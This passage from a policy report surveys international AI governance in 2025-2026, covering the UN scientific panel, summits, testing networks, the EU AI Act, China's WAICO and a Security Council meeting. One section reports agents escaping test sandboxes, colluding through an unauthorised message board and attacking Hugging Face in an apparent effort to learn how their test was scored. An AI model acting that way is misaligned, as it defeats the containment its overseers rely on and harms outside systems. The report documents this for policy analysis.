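Other critics accepted the panel but doubted its independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how the problem arose. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, had negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries that wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries refused any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should settle its own rules. The IPCC, by contrast, has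 a plenary of all its member governments that decides matters such as conflict-of-interest policy.

Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, yet Oweke counts four of its forty members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Governments also wanted to keep the UN Secretariat at a distance and were unwilling to put the panel's support staff under the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office coordinates the staff anyway.

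The fullest criticism came a week after the report, in Tucker, Dignum and colleagues' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). The panel had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed how much each gave, on what conditions, or what financial interests its members had. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, and a standing committee reviews IPCC authors' declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence that the panel had been captured.

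They also objected to how the panel handled evidence. Its mandate is to record disagreement as well as consensus, but its report presents a broad consensus and notes only that no member has to endorse every point. The panel also warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on developers' evidence.

The complaint about disclosure is the stronger of the two, because the panel depends on trust and could easily publish its members' interests. Avoiding company data would be harder, since there is often no other data on the newest models. The panel's critics have connections too. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the Omidyar Network has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published the critique. The dispute continued into September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest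 After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported links between the panel and people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts attendance at 163 national delegations, or 84 per cent of UN members. More than 3,000 people came, including over sixty ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, the meeting reached far more countries than the G7 or the OECD does. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

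The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw opinions converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its benefits against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can build and govern it.
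- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

Hardly anyone would vote against these four points. Five coalitions of campaign groups had asked for more, and Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* sets out their shared priorities. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, they wanted the summary to include prohibitions on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. None of the four points prohibits anything or sets a threshold for unacceptable risk, though the UN's advisers had wanted the dialogue to discuss such thresholds early on.

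During the preparations, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions and asked what mattered most. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. This is a problem for people who want a universal agency to restrain frontier models, because if every state had an equal vote, most would probably ask for computers and training before inspections.

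A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and nobody has yet authorised a third. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the dialogue draw up a single roadmap for AI governance, with the UN at its centre and steps in a set order. In Geneva, Guterres instead announced several more initiatives. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists a child safety pledge, a training network, a scheme for environmental transparency and a Global Fund for AI. In 2024, world leaders had declined to commit to such a fund.

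UN bodies were also competing with one another. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, had held its own "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva a year earlier. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summarises that meeting. In July 2026 the ITU's annual AI summit opened in Geneva on the second day of the UN's dialogue. A new ITU commission of about forty-four people, which brings together heads of state and technology executives, met the next day. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, called the scientific panel redundant, arguing that UNESCO and the ITU already covered the same issues.

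Oweke attributes this to donors giving the UN less money, which leads its agencies to compete for tasks that attract funds and to lobby governments to enlarge their own mandates at one another's expense. Kerry and colleagues had valued duplication for its resilience, but there is little reason to expect duplication driven by competition for funds to arise where a second body would be useful.

### Four summits and the companies' promises

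Britain started a separate series of summits in 2023. Its membership has shifted each time.

| Summit | Governments that signed | Leading AI powers that did not | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | To let governments test new models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | China | To publish a safety framework before the next summit |
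| Paris, February 2025 | About sixty, including China and India | The United States and Britain | The Seoul frameworks fell due |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than eighty | None | To publish statistics on how people use AI, and to test models in more languages |

The United States and China have both signed a summit's declaration twice, at Bletchley, the first summit, and at Delhi, the latest. At Bletchley governments named the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier models, while the Delhi declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, had already called the summits pageantry that drew attention to AI but ended in symbolic declarations. She correctly expected the Paris meeting to play down safety in favour of growth.

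The Seoul promise is the easiest to check. Sixteen companies, and later twenty, agreed to explain how they would measure severe risks, what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and what they would do if a model reached it. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. That is better than most voluntary pledges do, and the twelve included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which built most of the leading American models. But xAI had only a draft by the Paris deadline, then missed its own date for a final version and published one in August 2025.

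Companies have been less reliable about applying what they published. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and published its safety information only weeks later. That summer, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. They had no way to enforce the commitments, which include no penalties and assign nobody to judge breaches. Each company also sets its own thresholds and can revise them when a model gets close to them.

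### What the testing network has learned

The Bletchley promise of access for government testers led governments to create AI safety institutes, first in Britain and the United States. Ten members formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and India have bodies that do related work, but neither country joined.

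Several of these bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The changes reflected a political shift, especially in Washington, but testing continued. The American centre had agreements to examine models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Tanner and colleagues note.

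The network has run three joint exercises. They help show whether regulators know enough to write rules, because a rule based on a test is of little use if two laboratories test the same model and get different results.

1. **One model, several laboratories (late 2024).** American, British and Singaporean testers led a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had already published. They measured its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and how often it invented facts when summarising a text. Small differences in method, such as the settings of the model, could change the results.
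2. **Ten languages (early 2025).** The members translated thousands of prompts into languages including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, and tried them on two openly available models. The models' safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also used another AI model to grade the answers, and found that people still had to check its grades.
3. **Agents (mid-2025).** One group tested whether AI agents would leak private information or assist fraud, and another tested their hacking skills. Grading was harder than with chatbots. Testers had to read through everything an agent had done, because an acceptable result could hide an unsafe step on the way.

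These exercises were useful, and a central agency would have had to do the same work. But they were about how to test, and none of them tested whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. Britain and the United States came closer to doing that in late 2024, when they jointly examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' permission.

A worrying result would also have had few consequences, because only one member of the network, the EU's AI Office, has the legal power to act against a developer of general-purpose models. The other institutes can mainly give advice.

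Even within one country, several bodies share the work. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency in charge, and gave the institute that houses the testing centre only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the scheme would connect to the centre's tests. A month later in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations everywhere to pool their testing resources in its own initiative. The two efforts could share methods, but the American and Chinese sides could also end up rejecting each other's test results.

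### What companies report

In 2023, through its Hiroshima process, the G7 issued a code of conduct asking developers of advanced AI to find and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire about how they assess risks, secure their systems, disclose information, organise responsibility, label AI-generated content, fund safety research and serve wider human interests. The OECD publishes their answers.

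The first twenty organisations had reported to the OECD by the spring of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a large group from Japan. Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers were missing. Readers can compare the companies' answers question by question, but the OECD doesn't check whether those answers are true. A company can describe its testing in general terms and leave out a model that failed.

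The scheme's future depends on the G7's continued interest. Officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026, and speakers at a Brookings meeting that July described efforts to connect it with the OECD's categories for AI incidents. But G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in any of their texts from the June summit at Évian, where the heads of several AI companies joined them for lunch.

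Incident reporting is at an earlier stage. The OECD collects news reports, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities, and California's SB 53 covers four categories of incident. California and New York have worked together on definitions. Participants at the Brookings meeting feared that different methods would make it impossible to compare incidents across borders. For example, one authority may count near misses and another may not. An international body could agree on a common reporting form without inspecting anyone, so a small central institution would not have been premature for this task in 2026.

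### Laws and standards

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with forty-six member states, wrote the first legally binding AI treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the signatories include the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. None had ratified it by the end of 2025.

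Csernatoni describes the treaty as a set of minimum standards without strong arrangements for reporting or enforcement. Governments don't have to apply it to national security, and they can choose how to deal with private companies. A state could therefore ratify it and still ask very little of the companies that build frontier models.

The EU's AI Act has more force. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk. Since August 2025 their developers have had extra duties to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Most leading Western companies signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the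 law still applies to both.

The sixteen-month postponement of 2026 applies to the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Most of these duties will now begin in December 2027. The rules on the most capable models stayed in place. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were late. European standards bodies approved the first of these only in 2026. Twenty-seven countries with a common parliament and court struggled to keep their own timetable, and a worldwide regulator would probably find it harder.

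ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the best-known international standard for AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, for instance by assigning responsibility and reviewing risks, but does not limit models' capabilities. The committee behind it is nevertheless one of the few places where American and Chinese experts regularly write AI rules together. Standards can also reduce the number of rules, since companies and governments may adopt one text instead of writing dozens.

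The strongest intervention of this period came from outside these bodies. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The department lifted the order after eighteen days. Tucker and colleagues call this a reckless use of executive discretion, without a process set out in law, and they worry that dismissing existing regulation encourages more such discretion. The episode also showed that a frontier model can be stopped quickly. Users in every other country lost access because of a decision in which their governments had no formal say.

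### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony.

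The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia and Cuba, and puts the number of African states at ten. The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and India did not join as founders. The founders make up 15 per cent of UN member states, and China is the only leading developer of frontier models among them.

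China's main offer is help with using AI. At the Shanghai conference where the organisation was launched, China promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, and Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) presents the organisation as a stronger voice for those countries. The governments' priorities in Geneva showed real demand for this. Participants at the Brookings meeting thought the launch was mainly about appearances, and some suggested that China had helped other countries more by giving away open models than through diplomacy.

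WAICO seems unlikely to become the single institution that others have called for, although it is open to any sovereign state, has a broad mandate and has the support of one of the two leading AI powers. The United States is unlikely to join an organisation that its main rival founded and hosts. Even with full membership, WAICO would not be a global regulator, because the foreign ministry mentions neither inspection nor limits on developers. For now it is one more centre of AI governance, and its work on training overlaps with what the UN and the ITU are trying to do.

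The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 and aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other AI inputs. It had twenty-four signatories by late June 2026. Tanner and colleagues report fears that the two groups together will make AI governance look like a choice between two blocs. Some governments would rather not choose, such as Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. A country in that position benefits from being able to compare what each side offers, but this gives neither side much power to attach safety conditions.

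### Maps of the landscape

Tanner and colleagues describe three tools for mapping the work of these many bodies, drawn from a draft study called *Decoding AI Governance*. The "stack" sorts instruments from the abstract to the concrete, and grew from eight layers to fifteen between 2020 and 2025. The "map" places each instrument by subject, such as transparency or safety. The third tool traces connections between "anchors", which are texts that others build on, and "hooks", which are the links to them. For example, the Hiroshima reporting scheme is an anchor for risk-management tools and hooks into the EU's transparency rules.

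Such tools can spare a company duplicate paperwork if, for example, a map shows that its ISO/IEC 42001 certification means it already meets most of the G7 code. Officials and researchers who tried the tools in April 2026 asked for frequent updates and shared definitions of terms such as "incident". They also warned against calling too many texts anchors, since the label is useful only if it applies to a few. Most saw the spread of instruments as a natural result of how quickly AI is developing, and some thought many apparent conflicts arose because countries were moving in the same direction at different speeds.

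A count of initiatives gives a summit declaration the same weight as a law with fines. The total also depends on what the researcher treats as one item. The Hiroshima process could count once, or four times if its principles, code, reporting scheme and group of supporting countries are listed separately. A higher count could therefore mean that governance has grown or that researchers now divide it more finely. Gaps are also easy to miss, because a task that nobody performs has no entry.

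Counting governance instruments cannot show whether they changed what developers did. The UN panel found more than forty types of instrument, which rarely included any measurement of their effects, and it called the evidence of their effectiveness thin. A better study would follow companies before and after they joined a scheme and compare them with companies that stayed out. It would have to allow for the likelihood that careful companies volunteer first. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues asked for monitoring of conflicts, coordination and gaps, and the new maps mostly address coordination.

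### Who does what

The table sets out the position in mid-2026 for advanced AI.

| Task | Who performs it | Who or what is missing | Does anything bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel | American support; military AI; full declarations of interest | No |
| Deliberation | The UN dialogue, the summits, the G7 and WAICO | A forum with a lasting mandate that both the United States and China support | No |
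| Standards | ISO and its partners, European standards bodies, the G7 code | Agreed danger thresholds; campaign groups with the money to take part | Only where a law requires them |
| Testing | The network of institutes, mostly by agreement with companies | China and India; power to act on a bad result | In the EU, for the largest models |
| Company reporting | The OECD, under the G7 code | Chinese developers, Meta and xAI in the first round; checks on the answers | No |
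| Incident reporting | The OECD's monitor, the EU and some US states | A common definition and a worldwide channel | In the EU and some US states |
| Monitoring and enforcement | The EU for its own market; national governments | Any international inspector | Within each jurisdiction |
| Emergency response | Individual governments | An agreed way to warn others and act together | No international duty specific to AI |
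| Sharing access | UN agencies, WAICO and national programmes | Large and reliable funding | No |

The bodies have organised themselves to some extent. GPAI merged into the OECD's work, testers in ten places have compared their methods, and the two scientific groups share a leader and much of their evidence. Nobody ordered this, so Kerry and colleagues were right that cooperation can grow without a central body. This cooperation grew mostly among specialists from friendly governments, on tasks that required participants to give up little.

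New bodies have multiplied for talking and training, which bring hosts prestige and require little of members. Enforcement and emergency response needed new institutions more but attracted almost none, because governments would have had to accept limits on their own companies or share control in a crisis. Defenders of the network could fairly reply that a central agency would have met the same resistance. But they had also argued that many forums would find ways around a blockage, and three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, no forum had done so for either task.

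## The push for global oversight, July to December 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. No international body was responsible for investigating the break-in or warning other countries. By December, the heads of two leading AI companies had asked the UN Security Council for common rules. The United States had rejected any new global structure but had agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents.

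### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. METR also investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

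OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real systems belonging to outsiders during similar tests. In September Australia's Prime Minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia learned of the intrusion only months later, according to a headline in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

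The break-in is evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain a large group of agents for several days. It is poor evidence of how often agents doing ordinary office work would attack anyone, because OpenAI had set its agents a hacking test.

In 2024 the UN's advisers listed uncontainable and untraceable AI among the possible triggers for talks on a stronger institution. The break-in did not clearly meet either threshold, because investigators traced these agents to OpenAI and the attack ended. Governments had not adopted the thresholds anyway. California responded on its own by suing OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

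### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that spending on safety was no longer enough, and that developers had to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. METR later estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which supports this claim at least for Anthropic.

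Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, both responded favourably. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, objected to the person making the argument but accepted part of it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. At the time, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

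Karpf's suspicion is reasonable, although Anthropic's interest depends on who else slows down. Its competitors would gain if it slowed down alone, but if every company slowed at the same rate, the leader would stay in front. That is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the pace, even if Amodei is sincere.

### Four briefings at the Security Council

France held the Council's presidency in September and convened the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged to the Council because AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry. The meeting took place on the 23rd, during the General Assembly's busiest week. Of the 194 statements in that week's debate, 128 mentioned AI, compared with five in the debate four years earlier.

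Zhang (2026) reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that two Chinese AI companies were also expected to speak. But Xinhua lists only four briefers, none of them from a Chinese developer.

**Yoshua Bengio** asked for the most. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to release, and carry liability insurance. He also wanted a shared definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design. Bengio rejected the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race ("They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."), but he did not think anyone should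 count on them to slow down.

Bengio did not say which institution should do all this. In the three industries he mentioned, national regulators issue the licences, so licensing frontier AI would not require a single global agency. But without some international check, a developer could seek a licence in whichever country grants them most easily.

Sam Altman wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping humans in control, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for fast incident reporting and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share warnings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, adds that Altman did not want the standards to protect established companies or exclude developers of open models. A standards body and a reporting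 office could do this work.

Altman also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. A regulator could not apply that standard literally, because no test can show that a risk is zero. If testers run a model 3,000 times without a disaster, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of one per run is below about 0.1 per cent, provided that real use resembles the test. Aviation regulators face the same problem, so they set a numerical limit, expecting a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no equivalent figure, and the meeting did not produce one.

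Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted systems for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that matter for global security. He promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

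A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be easy to support, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any means, though it has no inspectors. A new ban would add most if it also required AI developers to block requests for help making these weapons and to let outsiders check that they had. Amodei's request for verification is therefore more demanding than the ban, and it is the only part of his list that might eventually need something like the IAEA.

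**Clément Delangue** heads Hugging Face, the company that the agents had attacked. He wanted developers to be required to share complete records of what their agents do, so that others could learn from an attack. He thought the greatest danger was a gap between those who have powerful AI and those who do not, and called for more open-source tools to narrow it. Because anyone can copy open models, they would make it harder for an agency to control who uses dangerous abilities. But the complete records he asked for would help any future investigator.

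The table compares the requests in Bengio's published text with those in press reports of the other three speeches.

| Request | Bengio | Altman | Amodei | Delangue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting or disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common standards for testing models | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Ways to verify compliance | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Licences for frontier AI | Yes | – | – | – |
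| A specific ban on AI-made biological weapons | – | – | Yes | – |
| More open-source AI | – | – | – | Yes |

All four wanted better information about incidents, and none of these reports has any of them asking for a single agency to do everything.

### The governments' replies

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting and came closest to proposing a global institution. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and to create a mechanism for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Such a "mechanism" could be an agency or a regular conference. He also compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age.

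Britain's Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that preventing a disaster could not be left to them, telling the Council "they are right". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Britain will put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so it is a better place than the G7 to seek their consent. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors, so Britain was proposing to centralise the rules and leave enforcement to governments.

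Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight. He warned against major powers seeking "digital hegemony" and against groups that force other countries to take sides, and he said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. These positions fit a universal UN forum much better than an inspectorate. A government can want public oversight of technology companies and still object to foreign inspectors in its data centres, and Fu does not seem to have offered to open China's developers to inspection.

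Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide its own controls and that any international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. A consensus rule would let any government block a decision, so a body that used one could hardly impose anything on a state that objected.

Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, said the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising a common defence, though he warned against both too much regulation and too little.

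Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected a new global structure on behalf of the United States. He said that worries about control of AI were no reason to pause its development, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". France and Britain, which also hold vetoes in the Council, supported global rules but could not override an American or Russian veto. The Council was therefore a good place for supporters to argue for an institution, but they were unlikely to be able to found one there.

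### Why the United States objects

Kratsios had been saying much the same for a year. In a September 2025 debate, recorded in the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Axios, 2025). In New Delhi the following February, he said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", arguing that AI cannot improve people's lives if it is "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

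Another reason the Trump administration opposes global AI standards is that they might reflect the wishes of adversaries such as Russia and China, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). It also doubts that AI poses risks large enough to need global rules. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that in 2025 Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

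Of the American objections to a global regulator, doubt about the risks is the one new evidence could most easily change. The fear of giving Russia and China a say would probably remain regardless of new evidence, because a universal body has to include them. So the American position is mostly that a global regulator is undesirable, and Washington has not said it would accept one later.

The administration still seems willing to exchange information with other countries, even China, its main rival, as long as no international body gains authority over American companies. In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", Nextgov reported. Three days after Kratsios spoke to the Council in September 2026, the United States and China confirmed an agreement on AI incidents.

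### The companies' agreement with President Trump

In September, American AI companies also reached a self-regulation agreement with President Trump. Such an agreement can start quickly because it doesn't need the consent of foreign governments, but for the same reason it gives other countries no right to check whether the companies comply. Such promises can spread abroad, as the White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 did, but they usually stay voluntary.

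Anthropic's later actions give some idea of what a company can do alone. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model to research stronger ones.

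These are difficult steps for a company with competitors close behind, but their effect may be tiny. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, and nothing obliges other companies to wait. Amodei set out principles for AI legislation in the same essay, so even he does not present voluntary restraint as sufficient. American legislation would bind his American competitors but not Chinese developers.

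### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had taken two small steps together in 2024. Their officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May, and in November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was useful, but neither side could check whether the other was complying, and it did not cover the commercial models that most worried the Council's briefers.

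In September 2026, after a three-day summit between Trump and Xi in Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting due by November.

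The channel's scope is unclear. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments did not say which incidents would be serious enough to qualify, or what each would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. That line only gave them a way to talk. In 1971 they signed a separate agreement that obliged each to tell the other at once about an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. So far, the AI channel only gives the two governments a way to talk, as the 1963 line did.

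A line between Washington and Beijing would also have done little in the known incidents. In July, the agents, their developer and their main victim were all American, so Washington might have seen no reason to call Beijing. The agent in the Australian database also belonged to an American company, and Australia is not part of the arrangement.

However, the channel connects the two states whose consent matters most. China is not in the network of testing institutes, and the United States is not in China's organisation in Shanghai. If a model spread across the internet or attacked another country's power stations, American and Chinese officials would need a quick way to establish that neither government had ordered it. A universal agency might be slower because it would have many more members to satisfy.

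Both MIRI's plan and networked governance could include such a channel, so it doesn't settle the argument about a central body. But it would make a later agreement easier if both countries used it honestly.

### An agency or a framework

People outside the Council continued to argue for a global body. One candidate to succeed Guterres compared AI with nuclear weapons. Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) until 2018, renewed the call for global oversight.

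The OPCW is in some ways a better precedent for AI than the IAEA. Private companies around the world make and use chemicals, as they do AI, and the same chemical can have both harmless and deadly uses. The United States, China and Russia all accept OPCW inspectors at their declared plants, whereas the NPT does not require inspections in any of the three. Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the convention that created the OPCW, and the convention came into force in 1997.

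Designers of AI inspections worry that inspectors will check only what a state declares, and the OPCW also has this weakness. In September 2017, while Üzümcü was in charge, it confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, someone used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia. The OPCW had confirmed only the destruction of the declared stock, much as the IAEA had once visited only the sites that Iraq declared.

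At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres made a more modest request, calling for a framework for AI risks within a year. Governments can agree on a framework, which is a set of definitions, thresholds or procedures, without creating an agency with staff, a budget and a mandate to act. The Sendai Framework for reducing disaster risk, which UN members adopted in 2015, is voluntary and relies on governments to carry it out. A framework can also be binding, like the framework convention on climate change, which governments negotiated in about fifteen months between 1991 and 1992 by keeping its commitments general.

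A year is therefore tight for even a vague treaty, but long enough for a voluntary text. The OECD's members agreed on their AI principles in about that time. A voluntary framework could supply two things that the Council's briefers asked for, a common definition of an incident and common standards for testing, but it could not make a developer stop. If governments want its numerical thresholds to have an effect, they will also have to decide who reports on them and what happens when a model crosses one.

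Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline. The second session of the UN's dialogue, in May 2027, and Britain's G20 presidency both fall within the year. Governments are also due to review the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. They could use that review to strengthen the UN's scientific panel and the dialogue, but it comes only about two months before the deadline.

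### Who heard about the cryptography findings first

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

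Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch to those standards. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the US government also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. The companies and the US government could therefore choose which other countries got an early warning. Most governments have no arrangement entitling them to one, although their banks and ministries may rely on the same algorithms.

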